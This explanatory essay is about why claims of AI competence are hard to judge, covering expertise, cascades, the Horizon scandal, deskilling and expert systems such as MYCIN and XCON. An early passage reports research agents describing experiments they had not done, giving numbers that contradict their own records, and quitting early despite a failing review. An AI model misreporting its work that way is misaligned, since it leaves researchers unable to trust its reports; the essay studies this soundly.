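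Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality, and the other was how to detect when a certain kind of model would fail. The agents had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each question. They ran experiments and fixed technical problems without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

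The agents started with ideas that the authors found reasonable. When the early experiments failed, the agents added caveats and scaled back their goals instead of trying something new. One stopped seven hours before the deadline, although its own AI reviewer had just rejected the paper again. That looks like a failure of judgment, since the agent had evidence that the work was poor and still had the time and money to improve it.

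Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own favorite approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. The researchers, who also included Kapoor and Narayanan, disclosed that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

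Independent tests also found that agents struggle with research:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The agents' best methods achieved at most 15% of its gains.
- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each on questions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

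These results show that AI is weak at research now, but not that the gap between its performance on open-ended and checkable tasks is growing. To show that, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to older and newer models and find that performance improved more slowly on them than on checkable tasks.

Some evidence also suggests that this division of tasks is too simple. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but only 25% for complex code that runs finished models. Code is usually easier to check than a research idea, so ease of checking can't be the only thing that makes a task easy for AI. The training method in Owen and Bye's test was also easy to check, because the agents could measure its gains,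 but they had trouble finding a good idea to try.

Mathematics doesn't fit the division neatly either. Software can check a finished proof, but deciding how to look for one is open-ended, and AI has become very good at it. That may be because a reliable check lets an agent try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, which a divorce lawyer or a bank manager can't do with clients.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. The gap will have narrowed if the original authors give the next agents a score of 5 and the researchers also report the papers that scored 1.

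## How do authority and routine use make a claim hard to question?

Few people would read a complete record of AI's successes and failures, even if researchers published one. Most take the word of someone who seems to know, such as a doctor, a ministry or the company that built the system. An authority effect is believing a claim because of its source's standing rather than the evidence for it. This is often useful, since a patient who insisted on checking the research behind every prescription might never get treated. But it also lets a false claim spread as widely as its source is trusted.

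In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He distinguished real experts, who know many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be experts whether or not they are. An AI system can have the reputation without the knowledge, and so can the people who recommend it. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018), Goldman later argued that algorithms such as Google's search engine can be experts too.

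### What a layperson can go by

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, but a layperson can look for the same evidence when judging an AI system or someone who vouches for one.

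Laypeople usually can't check an expert's arguments directly, but they can notice when one side of a debate answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Both signs are very weak evidence for chatbots, which can reply to any objection within seconds whether or not they are right. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people can make money from having one. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval have much the same incentive to make them sound confident. Checking whether objections are answered works better on the people who vouch for AI, because a reader who can't follow a company's statistics may still notice that it hasn't answered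 its critics' main point.

Appraisals include degrees and licenses, which established experts grant to newcomers and which are only as reliable as those experts' own knowledge. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. For AI, the nearest equivalents are exam scores and regulators' approvals, and each covers only the use that someone tested. A person who recommends AI may also have credentials in the wrong field. A famous surgeon, for example, may never have learned how to test software.

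A source's interests are often the easiest evidence to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies might sponsor studies mainly of their most promising drugs. Still, someone who reads that an AI system beats doctors has good reason to ask who paid for the test. A hospital manager who spent millions on the system will also want it to have been a good purchase, and a doctor who fears losing work to it has a reason to find fault. A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence, and outsiders will struggle to notice if everyone in the field does it.

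Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer now may later become one that anyone can answer. Only someone trained in astronomy can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A layperson can therefore check an astronomer's predictions without learning astronomy, and can judge an AI system's hurricane forecasts in the same way. This works only if somebody keeps a record of the predictions and the outcomes become visible, and for many decisions that people hand to AI, the outcomes don't become visible.

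Laypeople need some knowledge even to use this evidence well. They have to judge whether a track record in one field counts in another, or whether a sponsor could have influenced a result, and those who know little about the subject are likely to get this wrong.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman shows that the number of experts who agree can be worthless as evidence, even though it seems the simplest evidence to use because anyone can count. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

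Suppose an expert, X, endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a second expert, Y, endorses the same claim as X. The strength of the two endorsements together is:

[P(X endorses, if true) ÷ P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses, if true and X endorses) ÷ P(Y endorses, if false and X endorses)]

P stands for probability. The first ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so X's endorsement turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If Y is just as good and reached the same view independently, the second ratio is also 4, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94%. If Y repeats everything X endorses, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The same is true if Y repeats only 40% of X's endorsements, provided Y is equally likely to repeat true and false ones.

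Many endorsements of AI probably repeat an earlier claim without checking it. When ten newspapers report a company's claim that its system outperforms doctors, and a minister quotes one of them in a speech, a reader may see the claim eleven times, but the only evidence is the company's test. A newspaper report would add evidence if the reporter had asked a statistician to look for errors, because the reporter might then have dropped the story if the claim were false. Agreement among several chatbots may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train them on much of the same text.

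People can ignore their own evidence even if everyone is careful and honest. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens when people decide one after another. An informational cascade begins when earlier choices make it reasonable for a person to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

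Suppose hospitals decide one after another whether to buy an AI system that, at the start, is equally likely to be better or worse than their own doctors. Each hospital runs a small private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. Each hospital can also see what earlier hospitals chose, but not their trial results.

The first hospital has only its own trial to go by. The second can infer the first one's result from its choice. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. If both buy the system, the third hospital can work out that the chance of the system being better is 5 in 7 (71%). If its own trial then goes badly, the chance falls to 56%, which still favors buying. The third hospital will therefore buy whatever its trial shows, so the fourth hospital learns nothing from its purchase and is in the same position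 as the third.

In every 900 such sequences, the first two hospitals both choose correctly in 500, both choose wrongly in 200, and disagree in 200. When they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third hospital is in the same position as the first. So 2 in 7 cascades, or about 29%, are wrong. The hospitals do much better if they publish their trials and go with the majority.

| Number of hospitals | Chance that the majority of separate trials is wrong | Chance that the last hospital to choose in turn is wrong |
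|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 30% |
| 5 | 21% | 29% |
| 21 | 6% | 29% |

The 29% figure assumes that a hospital with balanced evidence tosses a coin. If it always trusted its own trial instead, 20% of cascades would be wrong. Real hospitals also talk to each other, publish some of their results and sometimes stop using what they bought. But a vendor's list of a hundred customers usually includes little about what any of them found, and if most bought because others had, the full list provides little more evidence than the first few purchases.

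Cascades are also easy to break, for the same reason. If one hospital published a bad trial, the next hospital with a bad trial of its own would put the chance that the system is better at only 38% and would decline the system. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review published thirty years later, describes how, in theory, cascades can stop learning completely and produce fragile mass behavior.

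### When the law trusts the computer

A belief is harder to challenge when an institution has built it into its rules. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption became notorious because of Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran it.

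The law had once been stricter. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone who relied on a computer's record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on reform, asked for views on dropping this requirement. Lawyers for the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, replied that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. The commission recommended repeal in 1997. The presumption replaced the old rule in 2000, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

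Suppose Horizon showed a shortfall of £10,000. Under the old rule, the Post Office would have had to start by showing that Horizon was working. Under the new rule, the court could presume this until the subpostmaster produced evidence of a fault, and only then did the Post Office have to prove that there wasn't one. A subpostmaster had little chance of finding such evidence without access to the system. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, accepted in February 2026 that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants".

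Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters based on Horizon's figures, the Law Gazette reported. That is more than 50 a year, up from an average of about six before Horizon. Such a large rise could have been a warning that the software was wrong, but someone who trusted Horizon could take it as proof that the new system was catching thieves who had gone undetected under the old paperwork. Because the convictions all relied on the same software, they did not independently confirm that it was accurate.

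The Post Office also used the threat of prosecution to make subpostmasters pay for shortfalls that didn't exist, according to Computer Weekly. Once a subpostmaster had paid, the branch's accounts balanced, and there was no longer any sign of Horizon's error.

It is uncertain how much the presumption itself contributed. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, states that nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster, as far as its author knows. The presumption may still have had an effect if lawyers who knew they didn't have to prove that Horizon worked never checked whether it did. The Post Office could also prosecute without involving the police or the state's own prosecutors, who might have questioned the system.

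Individual subpostmasters could not overturn the belief, but a group of them did. In 2015 their lawyers began searching for evidence of a cover-up, Computer Weekly reported, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that computer errors had caused the shortfalls. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself, according to Parallel Parliament. In June 2020 a review body sent subpostmasters' convictions to the Court of Appeal. The government overturned hundreds of the remaining convictions only after a television drama in January 2024, which contained no new information, made the story known across the country.

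### A rule that outlived the scandal

The presumption remained in force despite this. The government asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, but by September 2026 its consultation page still had no summary of the replies. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Levitt objected that such a broad rule could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would also cover text messages, medical records and police printouts. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March 2026, expecting the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. The bill became law in May.

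Levitt's objection has some force, since nobody wants a trial within a trial over every text message. But Levitt's own comparison of other countries, which Lord Arbuthnot read out, weakens it. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, it also emerged in August 2025 that England's own courts service had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

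Presuming that a computer was working properly doesn't establish that an AI system's output is correct. An accounting program that works properly adds up correctly, so a wrong total means that something has broken. But a face-matching system can work as designed and still name the wrong person in one case out of a hundred, so a defendant who looked for a fault might find none. Researchers at Probable Futures told the government that both the old rule and the presumption are outdated for this reason, now that police use AI to identify suspects and draft witness statements. The government intends any reform to cover evidence from AI.

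American federal courts are considering Rule 707, which would require a party offering a machine's output without an expert witness to show that the output meets the standard for expert testimony (US Courts, 2025). Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed the proposal in May.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A defendant wrongly accused because of a machine's answer knows that the answer is wrong and has a strong reason to dispute it. But when a system misjudges people in everyday use, they and the system's users may never find out.

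Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and an AI system approves 600 of them.

| | Repaid or would have repaid | Defaulted or would have defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Rejected | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The bank sees only the first row. Of the 600 people it lent to, 570 repaid, so the system appears to be right 95% of the time. But the system was also wrong about the 300 people it rejected who would have repaid. It was right about 570 of those it approved and 100 of those it rejected, or 670 out of 1,000 (67%). Lending to everybody would have been right 87% of the time.

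The bank may still have good reason to be pleased with the system. If a good loan earns one unit of profit and a default loses *c* units, the system earns 570 − 30*c* and lending to everybody earns 870 − 130*c*. The system does better whenever a default costs more than three times what a good loan earns, as it often will. The bank would be right to think that the system makes money, but wrong to think that it judges applicants with 95% accuracy, because it also mistakenly refused loans to 300 good customers, who were harmed by those mistakes.

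Banks also don't learn whether applicants rejected by loan officers would have repaid, so the problem is older than AI. But ten banks with different loan officers can catch some of each other's mistakes, because an applicant rejected by one may borrow from another and repay, which credit records will show. If all ten use the same AI system, they will all reject the same applicant, and no credit record will reveal the mistake.

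### Predictions that make themselves true

Keeping a record of outcomes doesn't always help, because a prediction can change what happens. Suppose an AI system predicts that 100 patients with severe brain injuries will die, so their doctors stop treatment. All 100 die, and the hospital's records show that the system was right every time. If 20 of them would have lived with treatment, its real accuracy was 80%. Retraining the system on these records would make it predict an even higher chance of death for such patients.

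Weaker versions of the same effect are probably more common. A lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default makes it harder for them to repay. If police patrol a district more heavily because a program predicted crime there, they will record more offenses, including minor ones they would have missed elsewhere.

A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, and then people will underestimate the system. If the system warns that 100 patients are about to get worse, and nurses act in time to prevent this in 40 of them, those 40 warnings will look like false alarms in the records. The hospital might then switch off a system that was helping its patients. In either case, the hospital could learn the truth by comparing these patients with similar ones whose doctors had not seen the prediction, but withholding predictions may be hard to justify once everyone believes the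 system works.

### Skills that fade

AI can also come to look better than people because people have become worse. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

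| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors became used to having AI on some days, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without it fell by 6 percentage points. The margin of error ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

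Critics doubted that AI caused the drop. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else that changed that winter could have been responsible. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that busier doctors may have been more tired. Doctors who had done thousands of these examinations also seem unlikely to lose much of their skill in three months. The third row of the table gives the critics some support, because even with AI, the doctors found fewer adenomas than they had without it in the earlier period. This suggests that their workload or patients had changed. However, the same result would appear if they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for. The study can't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason to look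 for loss of skill elsewhere, preferably over years.

If doctors do lose skill, comparisons between AI and people will become misleading. A hospital that looked only at the later period would see 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and might conclude that AI helps, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. But 25.3% is lower than what the same doctors had achieved a few months earlier. After a few more years, people may have forgotten the earlier figure. The belief that doctors do better with AI would then be true, but partly because acting on that belief had reduced their skill.

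People can lose a skill without being worse off. Most drivers who can no longer read a paper map still get where they're going, and if AI finds more tumors than any unaided doctor ever did, patients will be better off with doctors who depend on it. The danger is that when the AI is wrong, the doctors who might have caught the error will be out of practice.

### When backing lowers trust

Official or corporate backing doesn't always make people believe a claim. In an experiment that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in how rigorous they were and who had paid for them. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had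 paid.

Government backing can backfire too. In 2021 Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of Covid vaccines by leading Democrats, an endorsement by leading Republicans, or a neutral message. Those who saw the Democrats' endorsement thought worse of the vaccines than those who saw the neutral message, while the Republicans' endorsement made people more willing to get vaccinated. A source's standing seems to help a claim only among people who already trust the source. Many Americans distrust the companies that make AI, so a company's praise for its own system could persuade investors but put off patients.

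Neither experiment was about AI, and some of this suspicion is healthy, since Goldman would also advise a reader to discount a claim by someone who profits from it. But the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones. If a company's AI really did judge better than doctors, the company would probably have to pay for the trial that proved it, and might meet the same disbelief.

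## What happened when expert systems were said to match human experts?

In the 1970s, MYCIN matched specialist doctors in a careful test, but no hospital ever adopted it for routine use. A team at Stanford University had built it to advise doctors on serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human experts. Within a few years, companies and governments were spending heavily on such programs in the hope of capturing the judgment of almost any expert, but most of that hope had gone by the early 1990s.

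### One rule, from facts to conclusion

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about a subject, and the inference engine applies them to a case. Because the two are separate, experts can add a rule without anyone rewriting the program. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

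One rule for identifying bacteria grown from a patient's sample was that if they are gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, they belong to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule gave it a certainty factor of 0.8. Certainty factors run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), and 0 means that the evidence favors neither side.

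Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, follows this rule through a case in which MYCIN is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure about growth in air (0.6). The program takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It then multiplies this by the rule's own factor:

certainty of the conclusion = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

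If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two:

combined certainty = first + second × (1 − first) = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74

MYCIN chose its questions by working backward from a goal, such as identifying the bacteria. It found the rules that could help it reach that goal and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) showed that a doctor who wondered about a question could type WHY to see the rule behind it.

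The 0.74 is a certainty factor, not a 74% probability. Ten weak rules with a certainty of 0.2 each would combine to give 0.89, even if all ten relied on the same evidence. Some factors reflected both how likely an organism was and how dangerous it was. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, admits these flaws. The team kept the method because MYCIN's decisions were good and hardly changed when the factors were varied over a wide range. Its good drug choices therefore didn't show that it was well calibrated.

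### Ten patients and eight judges

The team tested those decisions on meningitis, an infection around the brain that doctors often have to treat before they know its cause. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the test. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The people could use any reference books and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, making ten prescriptions per case.

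Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged every prescription. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
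| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, that result supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists, but not that it was better. The patients' real doctors did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

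The meningitis test was a fairer comparison than several recent ones between AI and physicians, since everyone had the same information, the people could consult their books, and the same blinded judges marked both sides. Measuring the specialists also kept the team from underrating its own program. In two earlier studies of blood infections, most experts had approved of MYCIN's advice in about 75% of cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the team found this disappointing and wanted at least 90% before using the program on patients. The meningitis test showed that 90% was probably unrealistic, because Stanford's own specialists scored far below it.

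The judges in the MYCIN evaluation often disagreed with each other. Two judges chosen at random gave different verdicts on the same prescription about four times in ten. In one of the three cases that MYCIN "failed", the judges split four to four.

A later analysis also scored the eight judges' own prescriptions by their colleagues' verdicts. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They had an advantage, because they could look through the ten prescriptions before settling on their own. But if they had been the human baseline, the results from the same ten cases would have been less flattering to MYCIN.

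### Why no ward used it

By the time the result appeared in 1979, the team had stopped developing MYCIN's knowledge of infections. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, says the team had always meant to test the program on hospital wards but never did. The reasons had little to do with the quality of MYCIN's advice.

A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about test results already stored on other computers in the building. Most doctors would rather phone a specialist. The program ran only on expensive research machines and covered too few infections to justify the cost. Doctors at a teaching hospital either didn't need help with antibiotics or didn't want it. Funding was also hard to get, because medical agencies expected a finished product and the agencies that paid for computer research had no interest in finishing one.

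The team had assumed that hospitals would find a way to use a program that solved an important problem well. The chapter calls this naive. The fact that hospitals didn't use MYCIN is therefore poor evidence that its judgment was bad. But nobody found out whether it would have helped patients, because the test measured specialists' opinions of prescriptions for people who had already been treated.

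### How two successes became a boom

MYCIN's method spread after the team removed its medical rules and released the rest as EMYCIN, a tool that others could fill with rules on another subject. People used it for lung tests, electronics and tax advice. In a commentary on MYCIN, Wyatt credits this openness with encouraging experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s and helping to create a thriving industry. The AI pioneer Allen Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems" in his foreword to the book.

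Companies had a better reason to invest in XCON, which did useful work every day. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in so many combinations that its staff had to check every order for parts that wouldn't work together. DEC had failed to write an ordinary program for the job. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) described an expert system that turned a customer's order for one model of computer into diagrams of a complete configuration. DEC used it under the name XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

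At that accuracy, XCON would have got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong. But DEC could find these mistakes, because a computer with the wrong parts can't be assembled or doesn't run. XCON was good at its job, and DEC had the feedback to know it. The savings are less certain, since they depend on what DEC would have spent without XCON.

Other claims had much less evidence behind them. *AI memories*, an insider's recollections of the business, describes a small conference in 1984 where someone from United Airlines said an expert system for setting fares was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the speaker had misspoken, but others in the room took the figure seriously.

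The press and governments expected more of expert systems than most of the builders did. *Business Week* announced in 1982 that a "second computer age" was beginning. That year Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason with large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found the Stanford laboratory where MYCIN was built, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain began a program called Alvey, and the American military began Strategic Computing, which spent about a billion dollars over the next decade.

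Each government could see what the others were spending but had little new evidence that the machines would work. The spending may still have been sensible, because missing a real revolution would have been worse than wasting money on a false one. But a newspaper reader could easily take the spending as a sign that experts knew the revolution was coming.

Expert systems also gave little reason to expect one program's success to carry over to other subjects. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrasted a "low road", where programmers build in the specific knowledge a task needs, with a "high road", where a system has fairly complete knowledge of a subject and can use it for more than one purpose. The early systems took the low road. XCON's rules about cabinets and circuit boards, which were worth millions to DEC, were of no use to a bank.

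### What the rules cost

Even DEC's successful system, XCON, took a lot of work to maintain. It started with about 750 rules and grew to some 6,200, and DEC changed about half of them every year, or roughly 60 a week, as its products changed. Wright (1993) called keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the system. A new rule could also interact with old ones and make the program mishandle cases it had previously handled well, so *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change. DEC eventually created a new programming language to make XCON easier to maintain.

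A company that bought an expert system after a demonstration had seen what the rules could do that day, but not the work of updating them, which people would have to do for as long as the system ran.

The systems also failed abruptly outside their subject. The computer scientist John McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a man, and the program accepted it. McCarthy gave a more worrying example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. A doctor would know to replace the lost fluids, so the mistake might do no harm if a doctor was in charge. But it shows that a good score for choosing antibiotics was little evidence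 of an ability to care for a patient.

Many expert systems ran on costly computers built for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Sales of these computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines became able to run the same programs. The collapse was not evidence of how well the programs judged, but investors saw it as the failure of AI. Japan's project ended in 1992. It had produced working experimental computers but nothing like the conversational machines in the plan, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

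The best evidence of what happened to the programs is T. Grandon Gill's survey, *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995). Gill traced commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that by 1992 companies still used and maintained only about a third of them and had abandoned about half. Most of the abandoned systems were dropped because their developers had left, their users had never accepted them, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because they had failed technically or economically. The success stories of 1985 or accounts of the crash, read alone, would have given an incomplete picture of these outcomes.

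The correction went too far in some ways. Rules of the same kind still check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and calculate taxes, though hardly anyone calls this AI. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff wrote in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers.

### Do experts follow rules?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and applied mathematician, were the most prominent of the critics who predicted trouble long before the crash. They argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that expertise doesn't consist of rules. A learner driver follows rules such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting any. When experts have to explain themselves, they fall back on the rules they learned as beginners. A program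 built from those rules would therefore perform like a competent beginner and never like an expert.

The brothers supported this with a chess experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, had to add up numbers that he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still played at least as well as his opponent. If a strong player worked out each move by conscious rules, the addition should have made him play much worse. But the experiment tested only one player, and it doesn't rule out that people follow rules without being aware of them.

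The builders could reply that MYCIN had done well, however doctors reasoned. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that simple rules are enough for a program to reason at the level of an expert, at least where the possible answers come from a fixed list and experts can say what counts as evidence for each. MYCIN, for example, chose among 120 organisms. Yu and colleagues attributed its success partly to its systematic approach, since it never forgot a rare disease or skipped a question because the answer seemed obvious. Statistical formulas had outperformed clinicians for a similar reason.

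On this point the builders were right and the Dreyfuses went too far, because a machine may reach a decision as good as a person's by a different method. The clearest counterexample came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does.

But the Dreyfuses were right about how hard it is to get expertise out of people and into rules. MYCIN's team came to see this as the main bottleneck in building expert systems. The team's attempts to let experts teach the program directly mostly failed, so a programmer had to translate for them. The team also had no method for combining the views of experts who thought about a problem differently. Its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of the knowledge base. In fields where experts know a great deal that they can't put into words,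 the rules would leave out most of that knowledge.

Some of the sharpest warnings came from AI researchers. Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built XCON) complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. He suggested renaming such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. The same test works on the phrase "expert system". XCON could equally well be called a "rule-based configuration program", and that name wouldn't have led anyone to expect such programs to replace lawyers.

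In 1984, near the height of the boom, McDermott told an AI conference that many experienced researchers were uneasy because expectations had risen too high. Other builders were cautious about particular projects. In *Expert Systems*, a paper on possible uses in space, Buchanan told NASA that there were many opportunities but that many of them would need substantial research first. People outside the field had little reason to notice such caveats, which appeared mostly in technical papers and talks, while the promises appeared on magazine covers.

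### From oracle to assistant

Medical programs kept improving through the 1980s, and by 1994 doctors could buy several that covered most of internal medicine. Eta Berner and colleagues tested four of them (Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR) in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ten specialists supplied 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the case details into each program and compared its list of possible diagnoses with the correct diagnosis and with the specialists' own lists.

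The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant. On average, the programs left out more than half of the diagnoses the specialists considered reasonable. Yet each program added about two diagnoses per case that the specialists had not thought of and agreed were relevant.

Whether this was a good result depended on what the programs were for. They could not replace a doctor, because each missed the right diagnosis in at least 29% of cases and listed it among irrelevant ones in the rest. But they might prevent a mistake by reminding a doctor of possible diagnoses, as long as the doctor could ignore the bad suggestions. Berner and colleagues recommended that use but did not test whether doctors could pick out the good suggestions. Later experiments on wrong advice suggest that many would have struggled.

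The builders had already been moving toward programs that assisted doctors. QMR came from an earlier program, INTERNIST-1, that took in the facts of a case and returned a diagnosis. In 1990, two of its developers, Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, rejected this "Greek Oracle" model because it reduced the doctor to a passive observer. QMR let doctors look up diseases, compare them and use only the parts that helped. MYCIN's successor at Stanford, a cancer program called ONCOCIN, could also work as a critic. The doctor proposed a treatment, and the program interrupted only if its own plan was significantly better.

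### Watson goes to the hospital

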